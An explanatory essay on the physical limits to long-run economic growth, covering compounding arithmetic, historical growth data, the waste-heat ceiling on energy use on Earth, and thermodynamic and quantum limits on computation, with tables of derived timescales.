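# Physical limits on long-run economic growth, and what they imply about speeding growth up

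## What does long-run economic growth mean, and why ask whether it can end?

Economic growth is an increase in the quantity and quality of the goods and services that a society produces and consumes. World output has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, and most people think of such growth as normal. But every economy runs on energy and materials, and physical law limits how much of either people can reach and how much they can do with it. Physicists, economists and philosophers have tried to estimate where those limits lie. They disagree about whether output or human welfare could keep rising after energy use levels off, and about what a limit would imply for people who want to speed growth up.

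### Output and its growth rate

Economists usually measure output as gross domestic product, or GDP. Our World in Data, a publisher of long-run statistics, defines it as the total value added each year from the production of goods and services. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for inputs, so the flour in a loaf is counted only once. Real output is GDP with inflation removed, which statisticians calculate by valuing the quantities of different years at one set of prices. An economy that makes 100 loaves at $2 and 10 haircuts at $20 has an output of $400. If it makes the same loaves and 12 haircuts the next year, real output is $440 and the growth rate is 10%. If instead every price had risen by 10% and no quantity had changed, real output would have stayed at $400. Our World in Data points out that GDP is only a measure of growth, just as life expectancy is only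 a measure of a population's health.

A country's growth rate depends heavily on how rich it already is. The richest economies already use the most productive methods known, so they grow mainly by finding better ones, which economists call frontier growth. Poorer economies can also copy methods that exist elsewhere, and this catch-up growth can be much faster while it lasts. Japan is a clear example. According to Angus Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), Japanese income per person rose from a fifth of the American level in 1950 to more than two thirds of it in 1973, while Japan's output grew by 9.3% a year. From 1973 to 2001, with most of the gap closed, output grew by 2.7% a year.

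Frontier growth is the better guide to the very long run, because catch-up growth ends once poorer countries reach the frontier. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay from 2026, puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, likewise describes growth in income per person at the frontier as constant over that time. Physical limits apply to total output, which can rise faster than income per person because population grows too. In Maddison's figures for 1973 to 2001, world output rose by 3.05% a year and world population by 1.62%, so population growth accounted for more than half of the growth in output.

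### What compounding does

An economy that grows at a constant annual rate g compounds to (1 + g)ⁿ times its original size after n years. At 2% a year, it is about 7 times as large after a century and about 400 million times as large after a thousand years. Its doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. That is about 70 years at 1%, 35 years at 2% and 23 years at 3%.

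In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky takes 2% a year as a fair guess for frontier growth and projects it forward 8,200 years, which is less time than has passed since people began to farm. By then the economy would have doubled about 234 times and would be about 3×10⁷⁰ times its present size. That multiple is larger than a generous estimate of the number of atoms in the galaxy.

The choice of 2% does not matter much here. The economy reaches the same multiple in about 5,500 years at 3% and about 16,300 years at 1%. The exact height of a supposed limit matters even less. Ten doublings multiply output by about a thousand, so at 2% growth, a limit a thousand times higher allows only another 350 years, and misjudging the limit by a factor of a million changes the date by about 700 years. Very crude physical estimates can therefore still help show how long steady growth could last.

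### How recent steady growth is

The same arithmetic, applied to the past, shows that growth must have been far slower than 2% a year for most of history. Maddison puts world output in 2001 at about $37 trillion (in 1990 prices), and his lowest estimate of average yearly income for any region at any date is $400. If output had always grown by 2% a year, the whole world would have produced only $400 in about the year 726, enough for one person at that income. Maddison's estimates confirm that growth was slower, and the table gives doubling times calculated from them.

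| Period | World output, growth per year | World population, growth per year | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | over 5,000 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.15% | 0.10% | about 460 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.32% | 0.27% | about 215 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.93% | 0.40% | about 75 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11% | 0.80% | about 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.82% | 0.93% | about 38 years |
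| 1950–1973 | 4.90% | 1.93% | about 14 years |
| 1973–2001 | 3.05% | 1.62% | about 23 years |

From 1820 to 2001 output rose 53-fold, an average of 2.2% a year. Population growth accounts for about two thirds of the growth in output between 1000 and 1500 and more than four fifths between 1500 and 1820, though Maddison warns that his estimates for those centuries are more conjectural. For instance, he assigns China exactly the same income per person in 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, so those figures almost certainly did not come from measurement.

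Estimating growth further back takes bolder assumptions. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson used a series that Brad De Long, also an economist, had built by inferring output from population. This assumes that people lived near subsistence for most of history, so an economy that produced more simply fed more people. Hanson replaced the oldest entries with newer population estimates, starting from about ten thousand people two million years ago, and fitted a sequence of exponential curves to the data. In the version he prefers, output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by foraging, and about every 900 years once farming took over, around 4900 BC. He estimated that the industrial economy of his day doubled roughly every 15 years, which is closer to Maddison's figure for the post-war boom than to the one for the decades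 after it. Hanson had 54 data points for two million years, so the foraging figure in particular is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Still, the broad pattern is robust. The economist Wim Naudé estimates in *Melancholy Hues* (2023) that the modern expansion fills only the last 0.08% of the 300,000 years modern humans have existed, or about 240 years. Growth of a few percent a year is recent and has been brief, and it followed a long acceleration. Some researchers, including David Roodman of Open Philanthropy, have tried to fit that acceleration with curves steeper than any exponential.

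### Throughput, output and value

People often conflate physical throughput, output and value when they argue about limits to growth. Physical throughput is the energy and material that an economy takes in, uses and discards, measured in joules and tonnes per year. Output is real GDP. Value is whatever makes lives, or the world, go well. Most writers have wellbeing in mind, though some would add knowledge, art or the natural environment.

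Throughput and output have risen together, but by different amounts. Naudé cites estimates that yearly energy use per person rose about tenfold, from 6.2 gigajoules in the era when farming began to 61 gigajoules over the past 70 years, while output per person rose about 57-fold. The extra haircuts in the example above added 10% to output and used almost no additional material. A physical quantity can also grow faster than output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times more productive.

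The link between output and value is looser still. Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports that average income per person rose by 1,271% between 1820 and 2020. It acknowledges criticism of GDP as a measure of wellbeing but defends GDP as indispensable for research and policy. Few people would say that the average life in 2020 was fourteen times as good as in 1820. One common assumption is that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount. Under that assumption, if incomes grew at a steady 2%, wellbeing would rise in a straight line rather than exponentially.

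The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, doubts for related reasons that the value of humanity's situation has grown exponentially. He thinks it probably has if value is proportional to the number of people alive, but not on most other theories of value. Output and value may even move in opposite directions. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion farm animals for food in 2012, and they think it plausible that the world's total value is now below zero if the suffering of such animals is included.

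A limit on energy or matter therefore directly limits only throughput. It also limits output if every unit of output requires some minimum of energy or material. Those who reject that premise believe in unlimited decoupling, in which output keeps growing without matching growth in resource use. A limit on output in turn limits value only if value cannot keep rising once output has stopped growing. Both premises may be true, but each needs its own argument because physics alone can't establish either.

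### Stocks and flows

It also matters whether a limit applies to a stock or a flow. A stock is an amount that exists at a moment, such as the coal in the ground or the atoms in a galaxy. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the sunlight that reaches the Earth each second. A limited flow caps how much an economy can use in a year, but the economy can keep using that much for as long as the flow continues. A limited stock caps the total an economy can ever use, so using it faster exhausts it sooner.

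Growth in use makes a fixed stock run out much sooner. A mineral deposit that would last 1,000 years at today's rate of use would last 154 years if use grew by 2% a year. A deposit ten times as large would last 268 years.

GDP measures output over a period, and it accounts poorly for the stocks used up to produce that output. The World Bank series in Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* makes no deduction for the depletion of natural resources, so a country that pumps out its oil counts the proceeds as output and subtracts nothing for the oil it no longer has. Two countries with the same GDP can therefore be in quite different positions if only one of them depends on a resource that will run out.

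The same distinction affects how far growth could go in space. Ord observes that a civilisation spreading outwards in all directions might have resources that grow with the cube of time, because the volume it occupies does. This assumes that each new place supplies a lasting stream, such as starlight. If each place instead supplies a fixed amount of material or energy that can be used only once, each year's resources come from the newly reached outer shell and grow with the square of time.

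### Why the end of growth matters now

Limits on growth that are centuries or millennia away matter a great deal to longtermists, though they make no difference to next year's budget. Longtermism is the moral outlook that takes the whole of humanity's future seriously and asks how actions today could make a lasting difference to it. Longtermists start from how long that future could be, given that a typical species survives for about a million years and the Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion more.

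Ord pictures this future as a curve, which he calls humanity's trajectory. The horizontal axis is time, the height is the value of humanity's situation at each moment, and the area under the curve is the total value of the future. A future can be better because its curve is higher or because it is longer.

The picture depends on being able to add up value, at least roughly, and assign each portion to a date. Classical utilitarianism, for which value is happiness minus suffering, meets both conditions. A theory based on the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live fails the second, because nobody can split that average into yearly contributions. Ord also gives a year's value the same weight regardless of when the year falls, whereas economists commonly discount later benefits. Baum and colleagues draw similar curves but leave the vertical axis unlabelled to allow for different measures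 of a civilisation's total size. They caution that present notions of output, quality of life and even population may not apply to a far-future civilisation.

Changing the speed of progress has very different effects depending on whether growth ends. If value rose by 2% a year for as long as humanity lasted, moving the whole curve one year earlier would make every later year 2% better. If there is a highest level that physical law and reachable resources allow, the earlier curve reaches it a year sooner, and from then on the two curves are the same.

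Extinction would eliminate all the value that humanity's future could have held. If growth must stop somewhere, faster growth may mainly change when humanity reaches that limit, while avoiding extinction determines whether it gets there at all. Humanity will end one day in any case. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* lists decadence, exhausted resources and sudden catastrophe among the possible endings. It argues that the standard economic case for progress, in which a burst of faster growth brings a permanent benefit, leaves out this eventual end.

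Speed could still matter. Baum and colleagues ask what someone who counts all welfare equally, whenever it occurs, should put first. The candidates include preventing extinction and preventing any catastrophe that would permanently end advanced civilisation. But the same person should speed up new technology or space settlement if either could arrive before a catastrophe, and should improve lives in the near term if present actions have no lasting effect on civilisation's trajectory, or none that anyone can predict. Most of the earlier literature favoured one of the two kinds of prevention, but Baum and colleagues judged that it generally lacked the careful empirical study of possible trajectories needed to choose between these priorities.

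## How long can energy use keep growing on Earth and beyond?

Physical limits to growth are easiest to study through energy, because everything an economy does uses some of it and physicists know roughly how much there is. Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, published the best-known calculation on his blog, Do the Math, in 2011 to show that energy use could not keep growing at its past rate for even a few more centuries. He updated the figures in *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 comment article in *Nature Physics*, and used them to argue that economic growth must end too.

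### Murphy's extrapolation

The world uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (TW), or 18 trillion joules per second, which is about 2,250 watts per person. Over the past century the rate has typically grown by 2–3% a year. Murphy chose 2.3% to make the projection easy, because growth at that pace multiplies energy use by ten every century. The number of centuries until growth reaches a given limit is therefore the number of factors of ten between 18 TW and that limit.

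About 174,000 TW of sunlight reaches the Earth, nearly 10,000 times present energy use. If energy use grows tenfold every century, it would match that in about 400 years and the Sun's total output of about 3.8×10¹⁴ TW in about 1,300 years. The Milky Way has roughly 100 billion stars, so energy use would match the output of the whole galaxy in about 2,400 years.

In the blog post, Murphy also calculated how long solar power could sustain growth. Covering all land with panels that convert 20% of sunlight would supply about 7,000 TW, enough for 275 years of growth. Panels that were 100% efficient would add 70 years, and covering the oceans as well would add another 55. He started from 12 TW, but using the later article's higher starting figure would bring each date forward by only 18 years.

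The final step, to the whole galaxy, is impossible because the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, and even light takes 100,000 years to cross it. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) shows that growth would run into the speed of light well before the 2,400 years were up. If stars are spread evenly, a civilisation that wants 2.3% more starlight each year must expand its volume by 2.3% a year, which pushes its border outwards by about 0.77% of its radius. Once the radius is 130 light-years, 0.77% of it is a light-year, so the border would have to move at the speed of light. By the paper's formula, steady growth at Murphy's rate reaches that point after about 1,800 years.

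### The waste-heat limit

Heat would make the Earth unlivable before energy use reached any of those marks. Almost all the energy people use eventually turns into heat, including the part that does useful work. A moving car stirs the air, which warms slightly as the eddies die away. Murphy gives the example of a nail, which is hot after someone hammers it in. The Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space.

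The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate at which a surface radiates:

power per square metre = σT⁴

Here σ is 5.67×10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). A planet's temperature is therefore proportional to the fourth root of the heat it has to shed.

Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre on the disc that faces the Sun. The Earth's surface has four times the area of that disc, and the Earth reflects about 29% of the light back to space, so the average square metre absorbs about 240 watts. A surface that radiates 240 watts per square metre has a temperature of 255 K, or −18°C. Greenhouse gases keep the ground about 33 K warmer than that, at 288 K or 15°C.

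Suppose the ground is at 373 K, the boiling point of water. If greenhouse gases still account for 33 K, the planet must radiate like a body at 340 K. Since (340/255)⁴ is about 3.15, it must shed 3.15 times as much heat as now, or about 760 watts per square metre. The Sun supplies 240 of these, so human energy use must supply the other 520. Over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, that is about 265,000 TW, nearly 15,000 times present use. Growth of 2.3% a year reaches that level in about 417 years, which agrees with Murphy's "just over 400".

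The table applies his equation to a starting point of 18 TW.

| Years from now | Energy use (TW) | Waste heat (W per m²) | Average surface temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.04 | 15°C |
| 100 | 180 | 0.4 | 15°C |
| 200 | 1,800 | 3.5 | 16°C |
| 300 | 18,000 | 35 | 24°C |
| 350 | 57,000 | 112 | 41°C |
| 400 | 180,000 | 350 | 80°C |
| 417 | 265,000 | 520 | 100°C |

If energy use keeps growing, its waste heat causes almost no warming for two centuries, and then the temperature climbs from tolerable to lethal within about one lifetime. Waste heat hardly figures in today's climate debate because its effect is still so small. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) put it at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added.

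Growing energy use would endanger people long before it boiled the oceans. Balbi and Lingam, who study what makes planets habitable, use two lower thresholds. The first is rapid warming of about 6 K, which some ecological models suggest could collapse global biodiversity. The second is warming of about 42 K, at which the planet enters a moist greenhouse state and gradually loses its water to space. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, energy use growing 2.3% a year from today's level would reach the first threshold in about 270 years and the second in about 360. At 1% growth, it would take about 630 and 840 years.

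Their model, which they acknowledge is crude, treats the planet as a single point with fixed reflectivity. They checked it against detailed climate simulations of heat from industrial regions in 2100. The simulations gave 0.44–0.54 K of warming and the formula gave 0.36 K, so if anything the formula underestimates warming. Errors of that size barely affect the dates. Even if people somehow cut the waste heat from each unit of energy tenfold, those dates would come only a century later at Murphy's growth rate.

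### Does it matter where the energy comes from?

Almost every energy source adds heat to the Earth. Coal, uranium and fusion fuel release energy that would otherwise have stayed locked up, and all of it ends up as heat at the surface. Solar power beamed down from satellites also adds heat, because that sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth. Murphy points out that if people generated as much power on Earth as the Sun does, the Earth's surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's, because it has less area to radiate from.

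Fusion is the energy source people most often call limitless. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans' deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, holds about 1.6×10¹³ exajoules (1 exajoule, or EJ, is 10¹⁸ joules). That would last 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use. If energy use grew 2.3% a year, it would last about 880 years, and the oceans would boil in less than half that time.

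Sunlight collected on the ground is a partial exception, because most of it would have warmed the Earth anyway. But solar panels are usually darker than whatever they cover, so they absorb some light that would have been reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add heat equal to about 30% of the power they produced. Solar power therefore heats the planet much less than fusion does for the same power, but growth on solar power alone still ends in about 400 years, when it has used all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

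Shading the planet might also let energy use grow for longer. Andreas Hein, an engineer, and Jean-Baptiste Rudelle consider space mirrors that block 2% of sunlight and weigh around ten million tonnes, and find that they would extend growth by less than a century. Even if people blocked all sunlight and ran the Earth on fusion at its present temperature, they could use about 122,000 TW, which growth of 2.3% a year would reach in about 380 years.

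### An impossibility proof, not a forecast

Murphy's argument is a proof by contradiction. If energy use kept growing at its historical rate, the seas would boil within a few centuries, and about 900 years after that people would need more power than the Sun produces. Since that can't happen, energy use can't keep growing at that rate. Murphy called his assumptions "deeply flawed" in 2011, and in 2022 he wrote that nobody should take the extrapolation as a prediction.

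The proof is very strong because it relies only on the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the size of the Earth and a constant growth rate, and no technology changes the first two. But it establishes only that growth in energy use on Earth must stop within a few hundred years, not whether it will stop in 20 years or 300, or whether energy use will then level off or fall. Murphy thinks a peak within decades followed by a decline is the most realistic outcome, but his reasons are separate from this proof and more debatable. He argues that fossil fuels were a one-off windfall and that population growth won't continue for centuries.

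The proof is also about energy, not output. Applying it to output requires specifying how much energy a unit of output needs.

### From an energy ceiling to an output ceiling

Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, make that step explicitly. They compared world GDP with world energy production from 1960 to 2015 and found that GDP rose roughly as energy to the power 1.48. Doubling energy use therefore multiplies GDP by about 2.8, so each unit of energy yields more GDP as the economy grows. They then assumed that this relationship holds for several centuries.

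In the model, renewable energy adds no heat but needs land, and its supply is assumed to be limited to between 200,000 and 1 million terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Total energy use in 2017 was 162,000 TWh. All other carbon-free energy, such as fusion or power from satellites, is assumed to have unlimited supply but to warm the planet. The model assumes that temperature rises linearly with this heat, by 1.14 K for heat equal to 1% of incoming sunlight.

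They set the highest tolerable temperature at 7 K above the pre-industrial level. At about that point, according to a study they cite, some regions would become too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors for long. Greenhouse gases account for 2 K of this warming if climate policy succeeds and 5 K if it does badly, which leaves 5 K or 2 K for waste heat. They consider each climate outcome with and without a breakthrough in carbon-free energy, which gives four scenarios.

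| Scenario | Highest output (2017 = 1) | Year reached at 1% growth | at 2% | at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak climate policy, no breakthrough | 1.3 | 2042 | 2030 | 2025 |
| Strong climate policy, no breakthrough | 14 | 2284 | 2151 | 2107 |
| Weak climate policy, breakthrough | 1,784 | 2769 | 2395 | 2270 |
| Strong climate policy, breakthrough | 7,003 | 2907 | 2464 | 2317 |

The first row describes an economy that runs only on a low estimate of renewable supply. Hein and Rudelle expect output to pass the level in that row because the world will go on burning fossil fuels. Their result for that row is therefore that giving up fossil fuels under those conditions might shrink the economy.

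The last row is the most useful because its assumptions are the most generous. Even with limitless clean energy and successful climate policy, growth at 2% a year ends in about 450 years. The alternative climate models Hein and Rudelle tried lower the ceiling to between 4,500 and 6,300 times the 2017 economy, which would end growth at most 25 years earlier.

The assumption about efficiency matters more. At the highest ceiling, the world uses about 420 times as much energy as in 2017 and produces 7,000 times as much output, so each joule has to yield about 17 times as much value. Murphy doubts that better devices could raise output per joule that much. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. Most of the gain would have to come from people spending more of their income on things that take little energy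 to provide. If output per joule stayed at its 2017 level, the ceiling would be about 420 times the 2017 economy, and 2% annual growth would reach it around 2320.

If output per joule could rise without limit, however, there would be no such ceiling. Hein and Rudelle acknowledge that large-scale decoupling would overturn their result, though they find little evidence of it globally so far.

### Has the trend already ended?

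All these dates depend on a growth rate that may already be outdated. Balbi and Lingam quote the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko, who warned in 1969, during the post-war boom, that the heat people produce would rival the Sun's "in less than two hundred years" at the growth rate of the time. Murphy's lower rate gives a date twice as far off, and he notes that growth in energy use has been slowing for 50 years.

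Energy use has stopped growing, or nearly stopped, in several rich countries. American energy use was roughly flat between 2000 and 2020, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *The 250-year history of U.S. energy consumption* (2026). In 2025 it was 96 quadrillion British thermal units, below the record of 99 set in 2007, although the economy had grown a great deal since then. In the European Union, energy demand fell by 0.1% in 2025.

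Some of this flattening is only apparent, because when a rich country imports goods that it used to make, the energy used to make them counts toward another country's total. Murphy cites a study that found this accounted for much of Switzerland's apparent saving. World totals avoid the problem, and they are still rising. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts growth in world energy demand at 1.3% in 2025, after 2% in 2024. Qazinform's *Renewables lead global energy growth for first time* reports that the Energy Institute, an industry body with its own statistics, puts growth at 1.7% and total supply above 600 EJ, equivalent to about 19 TW.

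At 1.3% a year, the waste-heat calculation gives about 740 years to boiling point instead of 417. Slower growth delays the limit but doesn't remove it. Only an end to growth in energy use would do that, as Murphy argues, so the flattening of energy use in rich countries doesn't contradict his conclusion. It does make his scenario less interesting as a picture of the future, since the world may stop using more energy long before heat forces it to. The more important question is then whether output can keep growing after energy use levels off.

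Energy use also shows signs of growing faster, mainly because of data centres. US energy use rose by 2% in 2025, which the IEA calls the second-fastest rise since 2000 outside recoveries from recessions. The IEA attributes the rise partly to a harsh winter and to power stations that switched from gas to coal. Data centres accounted for about half the growth in US electricity use. Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026) reports an official forecast that US electricity use will rise from 4,195 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 to 4,397 billion in 2027. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that global electricity demand will grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027.

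These electricity figures overstate the growth in total energy use, because some of the new demand comes from electric cars and heating systems that replace ones that burned fuel directly. Data centres and electric vehicles together still made up only a small part of the growth in world electricity demand in 2025.

Nachtrieb and Smith think AI could change the timescale. Data centres' electricity demand has grown by about 15% a year for the past five years, and they calculate that energy use growing at that rate would boil the Earth in 67 years. But this applies the growth rate of one small sector to all the world's energy use from the start. By their own figures, data centres used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or about 0.25% of its energy. At 15% a year, they would need about 40 years just to equal today's total energy use, so the Earth would not boil for more than a century.

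Even that would require 15% growth for over a hundred years. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow growth much sooner, including electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training data. The two, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, present building solar collectors in space as the obvious next step.

### Moving industry off the planet

Moving energy use into space would avoid the waste-heat limit, because the heat would never reach the Earth. Hein and Rudelle stress that the energy has to be used in space, not just collected there. Satellites already do this on a tiny scale, using power in orbit to provide services that people on the ground pay for. Companies including SpaceX now propose putting data centres into orbit. Computing is well suited to this because its product is information, which can be sent to Earth without shipping any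 mass.

The limit would then be the Sun's whole output, which would allow about 900 more years of steady 2.3% growth. After that, growth would depend on how fast people can reach other stars.

The space economy would have to expand quickly to keep total growth going. Hein and Rudelle calculate that once the Earth's economy reaches its ceiling, total growth of just 1% a year would make the space economy larger than the Earth's within 70 years. To take over growth smoothly, it would have to be large well before then. Setting it up would also be expensive, with one plan they cite needing investment equal to 30% of world GDP in 2000. They expect that only a few percent of output could go to such projects, and conclude that the world economy would first have to grow at least tenfold. In their first scenario, where greenhouse warming has already used up most of the safe temperature range and no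 new energy source arrives, the economy never gets that large.

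## How much computation can a given amount of energy and matter support?

If machines did most of the economy's work, limits on computing would limit output. An economy that depends on human workers can add them only as fast as people raise children, but if AI systems could do the same jobs, investors could add workers by buying hardware. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated that the hardware for one such worker would cost about $15,000 at the prices of the time, assuming that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that the software is as efficient as the brain. The size of the workforce would then depend on how much computing the economy could build and power, as would the size of the population if software can have a mind.

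Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, calculated how many brains' worth of computing different power supplies could support. Sharma assumed that a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second and that present chips in everyday use perform a trillion operations per joule. On those assumptions, the world's present energy use would support about 2 billion brain-equivalents, and the Sun's whole output about 4×10²². Either number could be wrong by a factor of ten, because neuroscientists disagree about what to count as an operation. Both also assume present chips, and physical law allows much more efficient ones.

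### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

energy per bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings that receive the heat. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. Under the laws of mechanics, two distinct states never become the same state, so the difference between the bit's two starting states must be preserved somewhere else. It usually ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

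At 300 K, roughly room temperature, kT is 4.14×10⁻²¹ joules. Multiplying by ln 2 (0.693) gives 2.87×10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule can erase 3.5×10²⁰ bits. The Sun's output of 3.8×10²⁶ watts could power about 1.3×10⁴⁷ erasures a second. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a computer that shed all this heat at 300 K would need an outer surface area equal to that of a sphere with 1.7 times the radius of the Earth's orbit.

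Erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings. At 30 K, the same sunlight could power ten times as many erasures as at 300 K, but the radiating surface would have to be 10,000 times larger. Refrigerating the computer doesn't help, because even a perfect refrigerator uses all the energy saved by the cooling. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) makes this point about quantum computers, which operate at about 0.015 K on a planet at 300 K.

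### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. An AND gate, one of the basic components of a chip, outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 0. If the output is 0, nobody can tell which of three possible pairs of inputs produced it. A Toffoli gate avoids this loss. It passes its first two inputs through unchanged and flips its third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two.

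In 1973 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer can do any computation reversibly. It saves every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards until its memory is as it was at the start. In principle, only setting the inputs and writing the answer has to use energy.

Real reversible computers would still dissipate some energy. Stray heat and quantum effects occasionally flip a bit, and correcting the error means erasing the information about what went wrong, which dissipates at least the minimum energy set by Landauer's principle. Moving parts or currents also lose energy to friction, though they lose less when the machine runs more slowly. A reversible computer therefore has to run more slowly to save energy, and it needs extra memory for its intermediate results.

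### Limits on speed and memory

Reversible computers are still subject to a limit on speed. A computer performs an operation by moving from one state to another that differs detectably from it, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05×10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The most it can do is therefore:

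operations per second = 2E/πħ

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* applied this to a one-kilogram computer. A kilogram is equivalent to 9×10¹⁶ joules by E = mc², so the computer could perform at most 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors wouldn't raise the total, because each would run proportionally more slowly.

The computer must contain this energy but need not use it up. A reversible machine can draw energy from a battery for each step and return it afterwards. Landauer's limit therefore depends on how much energy a computer dissipates, while Lloyd's depends on how much it contains.

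Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, usually stated as mc²/h bits a second, where h is Planck's constant, or 2πħ. For a kilogram that is 1.4×10⁵⁰, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty principle, on which his argument relied. Lloyd's bound has a firmer basis because it follows from Margolus and Levitin's theorem.

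It also assumes that a computer's entire mass can be used as energy for logic, which no engineer knows how to do. The machine's memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, a one-litre computer would need 4×10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits, to get rid of the errors.

Ordinary matter is a more realistic basis for a limit. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored a bit and flipped it 10¹⁵ times a second, which is about as fast as the forces between nuclei and electrons allow, the computer would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity imposes tighter limits than Lloyd's. For the billion-degree computer, the limit is a thousand times lower if it works in parallel and a billion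 times lower if it works in sequence. For ordinary matter, even working in sequence lowers the limit only tenfold.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on memory. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most this much information:

bits = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

Bekenstein's limit for one kilogram in a litre-sized sphere, with a radius of 6.2 cm, is about 1.6×10⁴² bits. Only black holes reach this limit, and a one-kilogram black hole would be so small that it could hold just 4×10¹⁶ bits. Lloyd estimates that the kilogram could store about 2×10³¹ bits if it became radiation that filled the litre. Reversible computing cannot avoid a limit on memory, and it makes the limit matter more because it has to keep intermediate results. Bekenstein's formula is less secure than Landauer's because it relies on the physics of black holes, for which there is no complete quantum theory.

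### How far present chips are from these limits

Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, estimate that a logic gate uses 1,000 to a million times Landauer's minimum energy, and *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* gives 100,000 as typical. Dividing Landauer's 3.5×10²⁰ bits per joule by Sharma's trillion operations per joule gives a much larger ratio of 350 million. Sharma warns that this overstates how much more efficient chips could become, because each floating-point operation, a chip's basic arithmetic step, involves many bit erasures.

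A rough check supports the figure of 100,000. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists about 150 femtojoules (1.5×10⁻¹³ joules) for a floating-point operation on 16-bit numbers, enough to erase about 50 million bits at Landauer's minimum. If the operation has to erase only about a thousand bits, it uses about 50,000 times the minimum energy.

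Computing became more efficient at a steady rate for decades. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the number of operations per joule has doubled about every 1.57 years, a trend known as Koomey's law. At that pace, chips would close a 100,000-fold gap to Landauer's limit in about 17 doublings, or 26 years. Litowitz and colleagues' range for the gap corresponds to 16 to 31 years. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimated 15 to 60 years, a wide range because it was unclear how many bits a processor discards at each step.

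The trend is now slowing. Chips use a type of silicon circuit called CMOS. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* puts the minimum energy for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules per operation, which the best chips are approaching. Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS chips could still become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient, which would take 9 to 16 years at the old pace. Going further would require different devices. If efficiency doubled only every three years, a 100,000-fold improvement would take about 50 years.

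The table compares these gaps with the distance to Lloyd's limits. Sharma gives about 5×10¹⁶ low-precision operations a second for Nvidia's Rubin accelerator, an AI chip that entered volume production in 2026. For simplicity, the table treats it as a one-kilogram computer. The last column shows how long each improvement could sustain 2% annual growth if computing had to grow in proportion to output and the supply of energy and matter stayed fixed.

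| Limit | Possible improvement | Years to reach it, doubling every 1.57 years | Years of 2% growth it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS efficiency, low estimate | 50 times | 9 | 200 |
| CMOS efficiency, high estimate | 1,000 times | 16 | 350 |
| Landauer's limit, per logic gate | 100,000 times | 26 | 580 |
| Speed of a kilogram of ordinary matter | 2×10²³ times | 120 | 2,700 |
| Speed if all mass served as energy | 10³⁴ times | 180 | 4,000 |

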